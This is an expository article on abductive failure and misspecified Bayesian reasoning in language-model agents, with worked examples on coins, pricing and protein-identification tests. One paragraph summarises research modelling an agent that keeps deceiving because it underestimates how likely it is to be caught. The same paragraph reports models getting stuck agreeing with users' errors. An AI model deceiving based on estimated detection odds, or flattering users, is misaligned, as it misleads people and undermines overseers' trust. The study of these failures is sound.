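# Missing hypotheses and abductive failure in language model agents

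## What is abduction, and how can it fail?

Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them, as when a doctor sees a rash and suspects measles. The conclusion is a guess, and the reasoner may never think of the true explanation, which is then called a missing hypothesis. Abductive failure is a wider term that covers every case in which a reasoner ends without the true explanation, including cases in which the reasoner considered it and then abandoned it. These failures now matter in practice because language models look for software faults, suggest diagnoses and run scientific experiments, and much of that work involves finding explanations.

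### A page that will not load

A laptop's browser shows a general error instead of a web page. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), the first survey of abduction in language models, uses almost the same example, in which a browser error suggests that the Wi-Fi is down because a dead connection would produce such an error. Suppose that here the Wi-Fi is fine, but the laptop's battery ran flat and its clock reset to 2019. The browser now rejects the site's security certificate, a digital proof of identity that is valid only between two dates.

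Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. If no page loads when the router is off, and the router is off, then this page will not load. Induction extends an observed frequency. If this page came back within the hour nine of the last ten times it failed, it will probably do so today. Neither inference proposes a cause for the failure. Abduction starts from the failed page and proposes something that would make the failure unsurprising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), both induction and abduction go beyond what the premises contain, but only abduction appeals to explanation, though it may also use statistics. This distinction is contested, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman counted induction as a special kind of abduction.

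New facts can also easily undo an abductive conclusion, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever facts are added. If a phone on the same Wi-Fi opens the page at once, the reason for blaming the Wi-Fi is gone, even though every earlier observation is still true.

### Proposing an explanation and accepting one

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction", and in a lecture of 1903, in the passage *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he gave the inference a form. In substance it runs:

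Abduction starts from a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be expected, so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The pattern fits if C is the failed page and A is the wrong clock. But the clock already appears in the second line, before anyone has concluded anything about it. The encyclopedia's supplement *Peirce on Abduction* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that the schema cannot be the source of a new idea, because the idea has to be there first. Peirce had noticed this too. In the passage that gives the schema, he remarks that nobody can conjecture A until "its entire content is already present" in the premise. The schema therefore gives a reason to take a hypothesis seriously once somebody has thought of it, but a user who never thinks of the clock cannot write the second line.

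Peirce thought that people come up with hypotheses by instinct. Mohammadian, in *Abduction*, a historical article in the journal Synthese, quotes his remark that one could make up "trillions of trillions of hypotheses" to explain a single surprise in the laboratory, yet a physicist gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses. Peirce attributed this to an evolved talent for guessing. On Mohammadian's reading, the inquirer then ranks the guesses by how worthwhile they are to test, giving a lot of weight to the resources each test would take. Looking at the laptop's clock takes a second, so a hypothesis about the clock can be ranked first even if nobody thinks it very likely. Ranking a hypothesis highly doesn't mean accepting it as true. Peirce wrote that "abduction commits us to nothing". The inquirer then uses deduction to work out what else would hold if the hypothesis were true, and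 induction to check whether it does.

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, a stronger kind of inference that Harman named in 1965. The reasoner concludes that a hypothesis is true, and not just worth testing as in Peirce's abduction, because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's textbook version, the rule takes the evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, and returns whichever Hᵢ explains E best. The rule chooses only among the candidates it is given, so the best of them may still be false. Scholars disagree about how closely Peirce's and Harman's ideas are related. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, rejects the habit of treating Peirce's idea as the forerunner of Harman's, while Mohammadian finds both real similarities and real differences.

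Salimi and colleagues found that researchers use "abductive reasoning" for quite different tasks, and they divide the process into two stages. Generation means proposing explanations, and selection means choosing among existing ones, which the experimenter supplies in most tests. Without this distinction, the literature looks contradictory. Some work finds that abduction is easier for language models than deduction or induction, while other work finds that models struggle with abduction but do well at deduction. A model that picks "the clock is wrong" from four given options has selected an explanation, but this doesn't show that it would have proposed that explanation unprompted.

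### Where an agent's explanations arise

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that *Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes from the programmer Simon Willison. The software around the model that runs the loop is called the scaffold or, increasingly among engineers, the harness. Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the parts they assemble beforehand, such as the standing instructions, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that in practice these parts do not stay separate from the rest.

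When a user gives such an agent the laptop and asks why the page will not load, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes some reasoning, which may include a first explanation, and calls a tool, perhaps a network check. The scaffold runs the check and adds the result to a history of the steps so far. The model then receives the whole history and writes again, keeping, amending or replacing its explanation. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

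Explanations can enter at any turn of this loop, sometimes without being stated. An agent that goes straight to a network check, for example, is already treating the network as a possible cause. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, represent the agent's state at step *t* as the pair (*P*, *hₜ*), where *P* is the task prompt and *hₜ* is the history so far. The next action depends on that pair, so an idea that never reached the history isn't stored anywhere else, and the model would have to produce it from scratch.

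Some philosophers deny that any of this is abduction. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a model continues text in statistically likely ways, and that its output resembles abduction because the people who wrote the training text were reasoning. They accept that models seem to manage "weak" abduction, the production of a plausible story, but hold that models need some other system to check the story against reality. An agent's tools are such a system, so the objection applies less to agents than to a model answering from memory. On either view, if the diagnosis of the laptop is wrong, someone still has to find out where the process failed.

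### Four routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose the agent finally reports that the website is down when it is up. It could have made this mistake in at least four ways.

In one of them, the agent never generates the true explanation. It considers the network, the browser's stored files and the website's servers, but never mentions the clock. It finds nothing wrong with the network or the stored files, so it blames the servers by elimination. It was right to rule out the first two, but its conclusion is wrong because its list of possible causes left out the clock.

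The agent can also generate the true explanation and then drop it. Early in its reasoning it writes "the system clock may be wrong", but in the next line it dismisses the idea because computers set their clocks over the internet, and it never returns to it.

An agent can also keep the clock on its list of possible causes throughout and never test it, even though one command would print the date. It uses up its steps on more network checks, then names whichever candidate is most often the cause.

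Finally, an agent can fail to use decisive evidence that it already has. Suppose a tool prints a log in which every line is dated 2019. The agent searches the log for a server error, finds something that looks like one, and moves on. This can happen whether or not the agent had listed the clock as a possible cause. If it hadn't, the hypothesis was missing, and the agent also missed a chance to think of it when it read the log.

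All four agents submit the same sentence, and a grader who compares it with the truth gives each of them a zero. But a longer list of candidates would help the agent that never considered the clock, and not the one that listed the clock but never printed the date. A benchmark score that adds up these zeros hides that difference. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) notes that 75% accuracy doesn't show how a model fails in the other quarter of cases. The study instead examined 900 records of agents at work. One recurring pattern was guessing a database's layout without inspecting it, which is a clear example of an untested hypothesis.

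In a larger study, Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. A language model labelled the agents' actions in a balanced sample of the step-by-step records, or traces, as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, judging, updating or committing. People also labelled 25 traces, and their labels agreed with the model's 95.7% of the time. In 53% of the traces, the agent stated at least one hypothesis that it designed no experiment to test, and in 68% it gathered a result that it didn't use. In 65%, the agent based a hypothesis on evidence, so these agents often proposed a hypothesis successfully and went wrong afterwards.

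Those rates don't measure how often agents gave wrong answers. Agents ignored results most often in routine workflow tasks (82% of traces), but they also scored best on those tasks, because ignoring a result does little harm when the task doesn't require it. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also some way behind the best current models.

A written reasoning trace can leave out some of the model's reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a reading of about a thousand traces from a counting task. In some, the model reached the right number and then abandoned it, which is a small example of a dropped hypothesis. But the visible reasoning rarely computed the answer that the model went on to give. A trace with no mention of the clock is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the agent never considered it.

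An experimenter can learn more by changing the task, for example by adding "the clock may be wrong" to the request and running the agent again. If the agent now prints the date and finds the fault, it was able to test the hypothesis but had either not thought of it or rejected it too early (the trace may show which). If it still blames the website, the missing hypothesis was not the only problem, and the experimenter can then give it the date directly and see whether it draws the conclusion. One run is weak evidence, since the agent may act differently next time. *ProbeAgent* (2026) addresses this by building new tasks around a diagnosed error, each with an automatic check for success and a reference solution. The tasks keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, to test whether the error recurs.

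### Impossible to state, or only unlikely

A hypothesis can be missing because the reasoner has no way to express it. If a diagnostic program selects from a fixed list of forty faults and a clock fault isn't on the list, the program can't output that diagnosis, however much evidence or running time it has. Similarly, a statistician who fits only straight lines can't arrive at the true relation when it is a curve.

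Language models are seldom in that position, because they can express a hypothesis like "The laptop's clock is wrong" in ordinary English. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. The function that produces the distribution, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite sentence has some chance of appearing. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that this holds even for text split into tokens in ways the model's own tokenizer never would. However, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that they are "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

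The arithmetic is simple. Let *s* be the probability that a single attempt contains the true explanation, in whatever wording. The probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts contains it is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If *s* is one in a thousand, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of producing the explanation at least once, a thousand attempts give 63%, and three thousand give 95%. If *s* is one in a million, a thousand attempts give 0.1%. An agent sent to repair a laptop makes only one attempt or a handful, so the difference between "one in a million" and "never" matters to someone trying to improve the agent but hardly to the laptop's owner. Wu and colleagues found that a small model solved 12% of a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles with one attempt each, and all of them with 2,048 attempts each. Those are puzzle solutions, not explanations of faults, but the model likewise had some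 chance of producing each one on any attempt.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but successive guesses within one run aren't independent, because once "the website is down" is in the history, it influences whatever the model writes next. Some systems also cut off the least likely tokens before sampling, or make the model answer from a menu, and either can turn a tiny probability into zero. Outside such cases, a language model's missing hypothesis is usually one that it could have stated but was very unlikely to. The program with forty faults needs somebody to write a forty-first, whereas for the model, a differently worded question or one more line of the log can raise *s*, and further attempts raise *n*.

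## What does a Bayesian reasoner come to believe when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

More evidence can make a diagnostic program surer of a wrong answer when the real fault is missing from its fixed list of forty possible faults. Statisticians understand this problem best for a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. Such a reasoner makes no mistakes in arithmetic or logic, so any lasting error must come from its starting hypotheses or the evidence it gathered.

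### Bayes' rule and a measure of falsehood

Before seeing the evidence E, the reasoner gives each hypothesis H a probability P(H), the prior. Each hypothesis also implies a probability for the evidence, P(E | H), which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of H given the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

The denominator P(E) in Bayes' theorem is the sum of P(E | H) P(H) over all the hypotheses on the list, so the posteriors always add up to one. Even evidence that is improbable under every hypothesis can only move probability from some of them to others.

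This is how the agent in the laptop example could blame the web servers by elimination. Suppose it began with 60% on the network, 30% on the browser's stored files and 10% on the servers, and that a clean test result is twenty times less likely if the tested part is at fault. After clean results for the network and the files, the agent would put 69% on the servers, even though it had not tested them.

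A set of hypotheses is misspecified when none of them matches the process that produced the data. Statisticians call this setting M-open. It is normal in applied statistics, since the assumptions of a Bayesian analysis are almost never exactly true, as Jewson (2026) notes in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*.

To work out which false hypothesis the reasoner will end up with, one needs a measure of how false each one is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis H from the true process T is

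D(T ‖ H) = Σₓ T(x) ln [T(x) / H(x)],

where x runs over the possible observations, and T(x) and H(x) are the probabilities of x under the true process and under the hypothesis. In words, take the logarithm of how much more probable each observation really is than H implies, and average it over the observations that the true process produces. The result is zero only if H gives every observation its true probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

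The hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth may not be the numerically closest one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the hypotheses are 80% and 99%. The 99% hypothesis is numerically closer, but its divergence is 0.144 nats per flip, against 0.037 for the 80% hypothesis, because tails turn up ten times as often as the 99% hypothesis predicts. A hypothesis that rules out tails altogether has infinite divergence, and the first tail eliminates it.

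### Growing certain of a false hypothesis

The central theorem comes from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. As observations accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is. For a short list of hypotheses, the comparison includes only those with a prior above zero, and the conditions are mild. The observations must be independent draws from one unchanging process, and at least one hypothesis must have a finite divergence. Continuous families, such as all straight lines, also need technical conditions, for instance that predictions change smoothly with the parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger families, where the speed of convergence depends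 on the size of the family and on how much prior probability lies near the best hypothesis.

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses, 50% and 80%, equally likely at first. Their divergences are:

- for 50%: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020 nats per flip
- for 80%: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats per flip

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 50% over 80% by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. After 100 typical flips, with 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 0.625⁶⁰ × 2.5⁴⁰, or about 4,700 to 1. The divergences give the same answer. They differ by 0.0845, and *n* typical flips multiply the odds by *e* to the power of *n* times that difference, which is *e*⁸·⁴⁵ for 100 flips. Another 100 typical flips take the odds to about 22 million to 1.

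The data favour 50% over 80% by 4,700 to 1. This figure is misleading only if someone reads it as the odds that the coin is fair.

Jewson points out that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally don't fix misspecification. Misspecification also makes the reasoner's stated uncertainty unreliable. If the family of hypotheses contains the truth, then under standard conditions a 95% interval computed from plenty of data will cover the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Under misspecification, this coverage is no longer guaranteed, even if the target is only the best value within the family.

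If we add the true hypothesis, 60%, its divergence is zero, so it gains about 0.020 nats per flip on the 50% hypothesis. If it starts with 1% of the probability and the other two share the rest equally, it becomes as probable as the 50% hypothesis after about 190 flips. If somebody proposes it only after the first hundred flips, and the reasoner gives it 1% then, the 50% hypothesis already holds nearly all of the other 99%. The true hypothesis then needs roughly 230 more flips to catch up (ln 99 divided by 0.0201). Even starting at one in a million, it would need only about 690, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the odds against it. But with a prior of zero it never catches up, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior stays at zero.

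Two hypotheses can also tie for closest to the truth, and Berk showed that the posterior then need not settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds wander. After 10,000 flips, heads or tails will typically be ahead by about a hundred, which puts the odds above 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of two equally false hypotheses, though later flips can reverse them.

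### When actions choose the evidence

The coin behaves the same way whatever the reasoner does. An agent that runs tests or sets prices partly determines what data it sees, so the hypothesis that fits best can change with its behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what such an agent can settle on. A strategy σ, which may mix several actions, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

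1. The strategy is the best one available given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses θ that minimise K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a)).

Here Q(· | a) is the true distribution of outcomes after action *a*, and Q_θ(· | a) is the distribution that θ implies. The divergence for each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, by contrast, requires beliefs to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

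One of their examples is a seller who has no costs and can charge either 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so she earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, and should always charge 2. She doesn't know this, and believes that average sales equal *a* − *b* × price, with *a* somewhere between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values, *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, both lie outside those ranges.

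If she always charges 2, she sells 34 units on average, which *a* = 40 and *b* = 3 fit perfectly. But with those values she would expect to sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, so she raises her price. If she always charges 10, she sells 2 units on average. Every pair of values in her range that fits this figure implies that she would earn more at the low price, so she cuts her price again. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and she believes that *a* = 40 and *b* = 10/3. She then expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. Both would earn her 66.7, so she has no reason to prefer one price.

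Her sales forecast is wrong at both prices, but her forecast of average revenue is exactly right because the best-fitting *b* makes the two errors cancel. She could watch her total revenue for years without discovering the mistake, though she would see it if she recorded sales at each price separately. The mistake costs her only about 2% of her revenue here, but the theory does not guarantee a small loss in general. Misspecified learners also don't always reach an equilibrium. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that a learner's actions sometimes never converge.

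The formula for K also gives no weight to actions that the agent never takes. A reasoner whose list does contain the truth can therefore stay wrong indefinitely if it never runs the test that would distinguish the truth from the other hypotheses. This can happen to the laptop agent, which listed the clock among its hypotheses but never printed the date.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to language models. In its model of deception, an agent estimates the probability that someone will catch it, but can represent only values in a certain interval. Suppose the interval runs from 5% to 20%, the agent does better by deceiving whenever the probability is below 30%, and the true probability is 60%. The agent's estimate rises to 20% but no further, however often people catch it, so it keeps deceiving. A harsher environment doesn't change this unless it also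 moves the 30% threshold.

They also tested six families of models, treating the history in the prompt as the agent's evidence. A model repeatedly chose between agreeing with a user's error and correcting it, and each choice had its own fixed chance of a reward. When both choices usually earned a reward, models often got stuck on agreeing, although correcting the user would usually have earned one too. When neither choice usually earned a reward, they kept switching. The theory predicts both patterns, but a simple habit of repeating whatever last earned a reward would also produce them, so this is weak evidence that the models were choosing from a restricted set of hypotheses.

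### Missing even the best available hypothesis

By Berk's theorem, a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false still ends up with the best of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that this can fail in ordinary regression, the fitting of a line or curve to data.

In their simplest experiment, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew *x* at random between −1 and 1 and made *y* pure noise around zero. On tails, they set both *x* and *y* to exactly zero. The hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, each with the same amount of noise everywhere. All of these are false, because half of the points have no noise. The flat line *y* = 0 is the best hypothesis both by Kullback–Leibler divergence and for predicting *y*. It belongs to the simplest model, which had a substantial prior.

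In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the number of points grew, and these models predicted badly. With 100 points, the average curve under the posterior already wiggled well away from the correct flat line. Bayes' rule did very well when they left out the points at zero, even though those points lie exactly on that line.

They call the cause hypercompression, which arises because a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any single one. Even in the coin example, mixing two parts of the 50% hypothesis with one part of the 80% hypothesis predicts heads at exactly 60%. Bayes' rule doesn't keep that mixture, but methods such as stacking, which choose weights for their predictive success, can. In the regression, a mixture of wiggly curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere can imitate noise that vanishes at zero, which no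 single curve on the list can do. The mixture therefore predicts well even though the individual curves in it are far from the truth.

Their remedy is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the polynomial example the right value was about 0.4. An earlier and longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), gives an algorithm, SafeBayes, for finding this value. For each candidate η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order, updates on the points so far, and predicts the next point. It scores each prediction by the average loss of the individual hypotheses, weighted by their posterior, rather than by the loss of their mixture. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Scoring the mixture instead, as a Bayesian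 would naturally do, tends to select a value close to 1, which brings the problem back.

In the simulations, SafeBayes did about as well as Bayes' rule when a hypothesis on the list was true and far better when none was. Grünwald and van Ommen note that finite simulations can't prove that the posterior would fail with unlimited data. The example is also artificial, although the effect persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points also had a little noise. Other statisticians choose η by different criteria, for example so that intervals have the right coverage over repeated samples. Jewson notes that no single η can in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

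Down-weighting the evidence reduces false confidence, but it doesn't supply a missing hypothesis. With η at 0.4, the odds for the 50% coin after 100 flips are 29 to 1 instead of 4,700 to 1. That is more sensible, but the reasoner still settles on the 50% hypothesis in the end. Down-weighting also makes the reasoner slower to accept the truth once somebody proposes it. The late proposal of 60% would need about 570 flips to reach even odds, instead of 230.

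### Does the theory apply to language models?

A language model has no explicit list of hypotheses with a prior for each. The nearest thing to a prior is the probability that the model will write a given explanation, which is hardly ever exactly zero. Even a one-in-a-million hypothesis about the coin needed only 690 flips, but that result depends on the reasoner updating every hypothesis after every flip, including the very unlikely ones. Nothing guarantees that a model does this for explanations it hasn't written down. The probability of writing an explanation also isn't a degree of belief in it, because a model may repeat an explanation just because people often write it.

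The theory fits better if the hypotheses are the explanations that an agent has written into its history and is now comparing. An explanation outside that list has, in effect, a probability of zero, and evidence that should favour it instead favours the closest explanation on the list. But unlike the program with forty faults, the agent can add to its list.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested whether models follow Bayes' rule even for the hypotheses they do have, starting with whether their stated probabilities obey the basic laws of probability. If a model puts 60% on one outcome and 50% on the only alternative, a bettor can sell it a bet on each, paying 1 if it wins, for a total of 1.10 and will have to pay back exactly 1. Across 30 sets of questions about future events, most of the models' answers could be exploited in this way when each question came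 in a separate conversation. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model's probabilities can therefore be coherent within one conversation without reflecting a set of beliefs that lasts between conversations.

The main tests were two games. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify one of 40 animals, and it kept a list of candidates that it pruned and extended after every answer. In ProteinWorld, a game built for the study, the model had to identify one of eight invented proteins. It received the prior, the exact probability distributions and the results of up to six experiments, so its answer could be compared with the correct posterior.

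Models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning did badly at both games. On average, each of the five ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. In one small ProteinWorld case, Gemma 4 31B gave the leading protein a probability of 64% without reasoning and the correct 96.7% when it could reason first. With reasoning, it also matched the Bayesian program over whole games of the simple version.

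A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so the solver needs a simulation. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one such case with four proteins, under three conditions:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Glycorectin | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
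| Luminase | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With reasoning alone, the model correctly decided that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the results. With code, it wrote a working simulation and came very close to the correct answer. When told not to simulate, it argued, too crudely, that two of the proteins could hardly have produced the observations. It gave each a probability of zero, when together they should have received 42%. Even if one of them were the true protein, no later experiment could raise its probability above zero by Bayes' rule, so the model had turned a plausible hypothesis into a missing one.

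These results are encouraging about updating, especially since Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the best current models. But the true protein was always on the list. Berk's theorem predicts that if the experimenters had left it off, a model that updated perfectly would have become certain of the closest wrong protein as results accumulated. In Twenty Questions, the list could omit the right animal, but the test of updating compared the model with Bayes' rule applied to the same list, so an omission didn't count against the model.

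The other study of October 2026, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), looked inside the models. In its task, a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and sees after each round which flight the user preferred. The user weighs departure time, duration, stops and price in a fixed but hidden way. The study compared two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, that differed only in their extra training. One copy learned to imitate the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, including its reasonable mistakes in early rounds. The other learned from the users' true choices.

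The copy trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the right answers and 33% expected by chance. Its errors were also more sensible, because they more often matched the program's second choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues then estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, and altered that activity to implant a different belief. Given the new belief, the Bayes-trained copy correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time. The other copy did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

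Feeding each copy's estimated beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight raised the Bayes-trained copy's agreement with the Bayesian program only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs rather than from failing to use them. The other copy's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had information about the user that it wasn't using.

In this task, too, the hypotheses included the truth, because every simulated user scored flights by a weighted sum of the same four features. A real traveller might mind a stopover only on a long flight, and no set of fixed weights can express that preference. The Bayesian program would settle on whichever weights came closest, and a model trained to imitate it would not have learned to look for other hypotheses.

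## How can a reasoner tell that all its hypotheses are false?

A reasoner can't tell from the posterior that its whole list is wrong, because the posterior compares the hypotheses only with one another. In the coin example, a reasoner who considers only 50% and 80% heads becomes nearly certain of 50%, the closer of the two, although the true figure is 60%. To detect the error, the reasoner has to use something else, such as its past record or a comparison between the data and what the leading hypothesis predicted. Even then, it can know that every explanation on its list is false without knowing the true one.

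### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers discuss this problem as an objection to Harman's rule, inference to the best explanation. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, a set in which every explanation is false. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, illustrates this by adapting one of van Fraassen's examples. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They don't think of a mouse, but they do think of three other explanations: somebody is playing an elaborate prank, they are hallucinating and losing their memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so under the rule they should believe it.

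Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the rule would face a problem even if the best of all possible explanations were generally true. People can choose only among explanations they have thought of, so they need a further premise to conclude that the best of these is true.

Peter Lipton, a prominent defender of the rule, replied that a reasoner can always compare a hypothesis with its own negation. Either there was a burglary or there wasn't, so the two hypotheses cover every possibility. But "there was no burglary" doesn't explain the broken lock or the overturned furniture. Dellsén objects that almost any explanation, including the prank, would beat its negation. Lipton also suggested an indirect comparison. "There was a burglary at three o'clock" implies that there was a burglary,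 so if the detailed version beats "no burglary", the plain version does too. This still requires a comparison with "no burglary", which doesn't explain the evidence.

Lipton's other reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists rank theories reliably. Lipton argues that they use background theories to do this, so those theories must be mostly true. Scientists arrived at the background theories by proposing and ranking earlier candidates, so they must be good at proposing true ones. Dellsén answers that "reliably" is ambiguous. If it means ranking theories by the available evidence, scientists' background theories could still be false, because evidence can mislead. If it means ranking them by closeness to the truth, scientists can't do it reliably. For example, geologists once had good evidence that the continents were fixed, and the balance of evidence shifted towards continental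 drift only in the 1950s or 1960s.

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the objection blames a rule of inference for bad inputs, since even a valid deduction can reach a false conclusion from false premises. But the premises in the cheese example are true. There was scratching, and the prank is the best of the three explanations. The conclusion is still improbable, which can't happen when a valid deduction starts from true premises.

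Dellsén's answers succeed against the rule as philosophers usually state it, but Schupbach is still right about where the mistake occurred. The person with the missing cheese ranked the three explanations correctly, and a better way of ranking them would not have led that person to consider a mouse.

Other philosophers change the rule. Alan Musgrave proposed that the best explanation must also be good enough, but Dellsén notes that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, allows the inference only once the reasoner has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so the inference comes late in an inquiry. Dellsén prefers to weaken the conclusion and treat the best explanation as a working hypothesis that guides further investigation, as in Peirce's version of abduction. An agent that follows this advice can suspect that the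 web servers caused the laptop's error and run another test, but it shouldn't name them as the cause in its final report merely because they explain the error better than the other candidates.

### Learning from past omissions

A history of missing hypotheses is one reason to suspect that the current list is incomplete. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that researchers in fundamental science have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had without thinking of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well and that later scientists adopted. Stanford calls these unconceived alternatives and infers that today's scientists probably overlook some too. One of his cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin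 never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

The inference depends on how much today's science resembles past science. A possible objection is that far more people now look for alternatives, with much better instruments. Stanford's cases also concern deep theories about things that nobody at the time could inspect, so they are weak evidence about laptop faults, most of which some technician has seen before.

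Engineers can measure how often an agent's list of hypotheses omits the true fault. If they review a thousand solved cases and find that it was missing in 80, they have good reason to assign a probability of about 8% to "something else" at the start of the next similar case.

### A hypothesis for everything else

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis to a Bayesian's list of hypotheses, which says that none of the others is true. This guarantees that the list includes a true hypothesis. But Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, and the catch-all makes no definite prediction because it covers some explanations that make the evidence certain and others that make it impossible.

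*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, for a careless one. If she initially thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, she is now practically certain that this one is careless.

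Now suppose she had kept 1% for the catch-all and split the rest equally. After five positives, the catch-all has 97% of the total if the probability of that result under it is one half, but less than 0.01% if that probability is one in a million. She can't work out which figure to use from anything in the restaurant.

A reasoner can also fail to notice that a question has a catch-all. *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces an exchange between the statisticians George Barnard and L. J. Savage, in which Savage replied with the example of measuring the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass, and then the idea of a melting point wouldn't properly apply. Bayes' rule gives a distribution for the melting point on the assumption that there is one.

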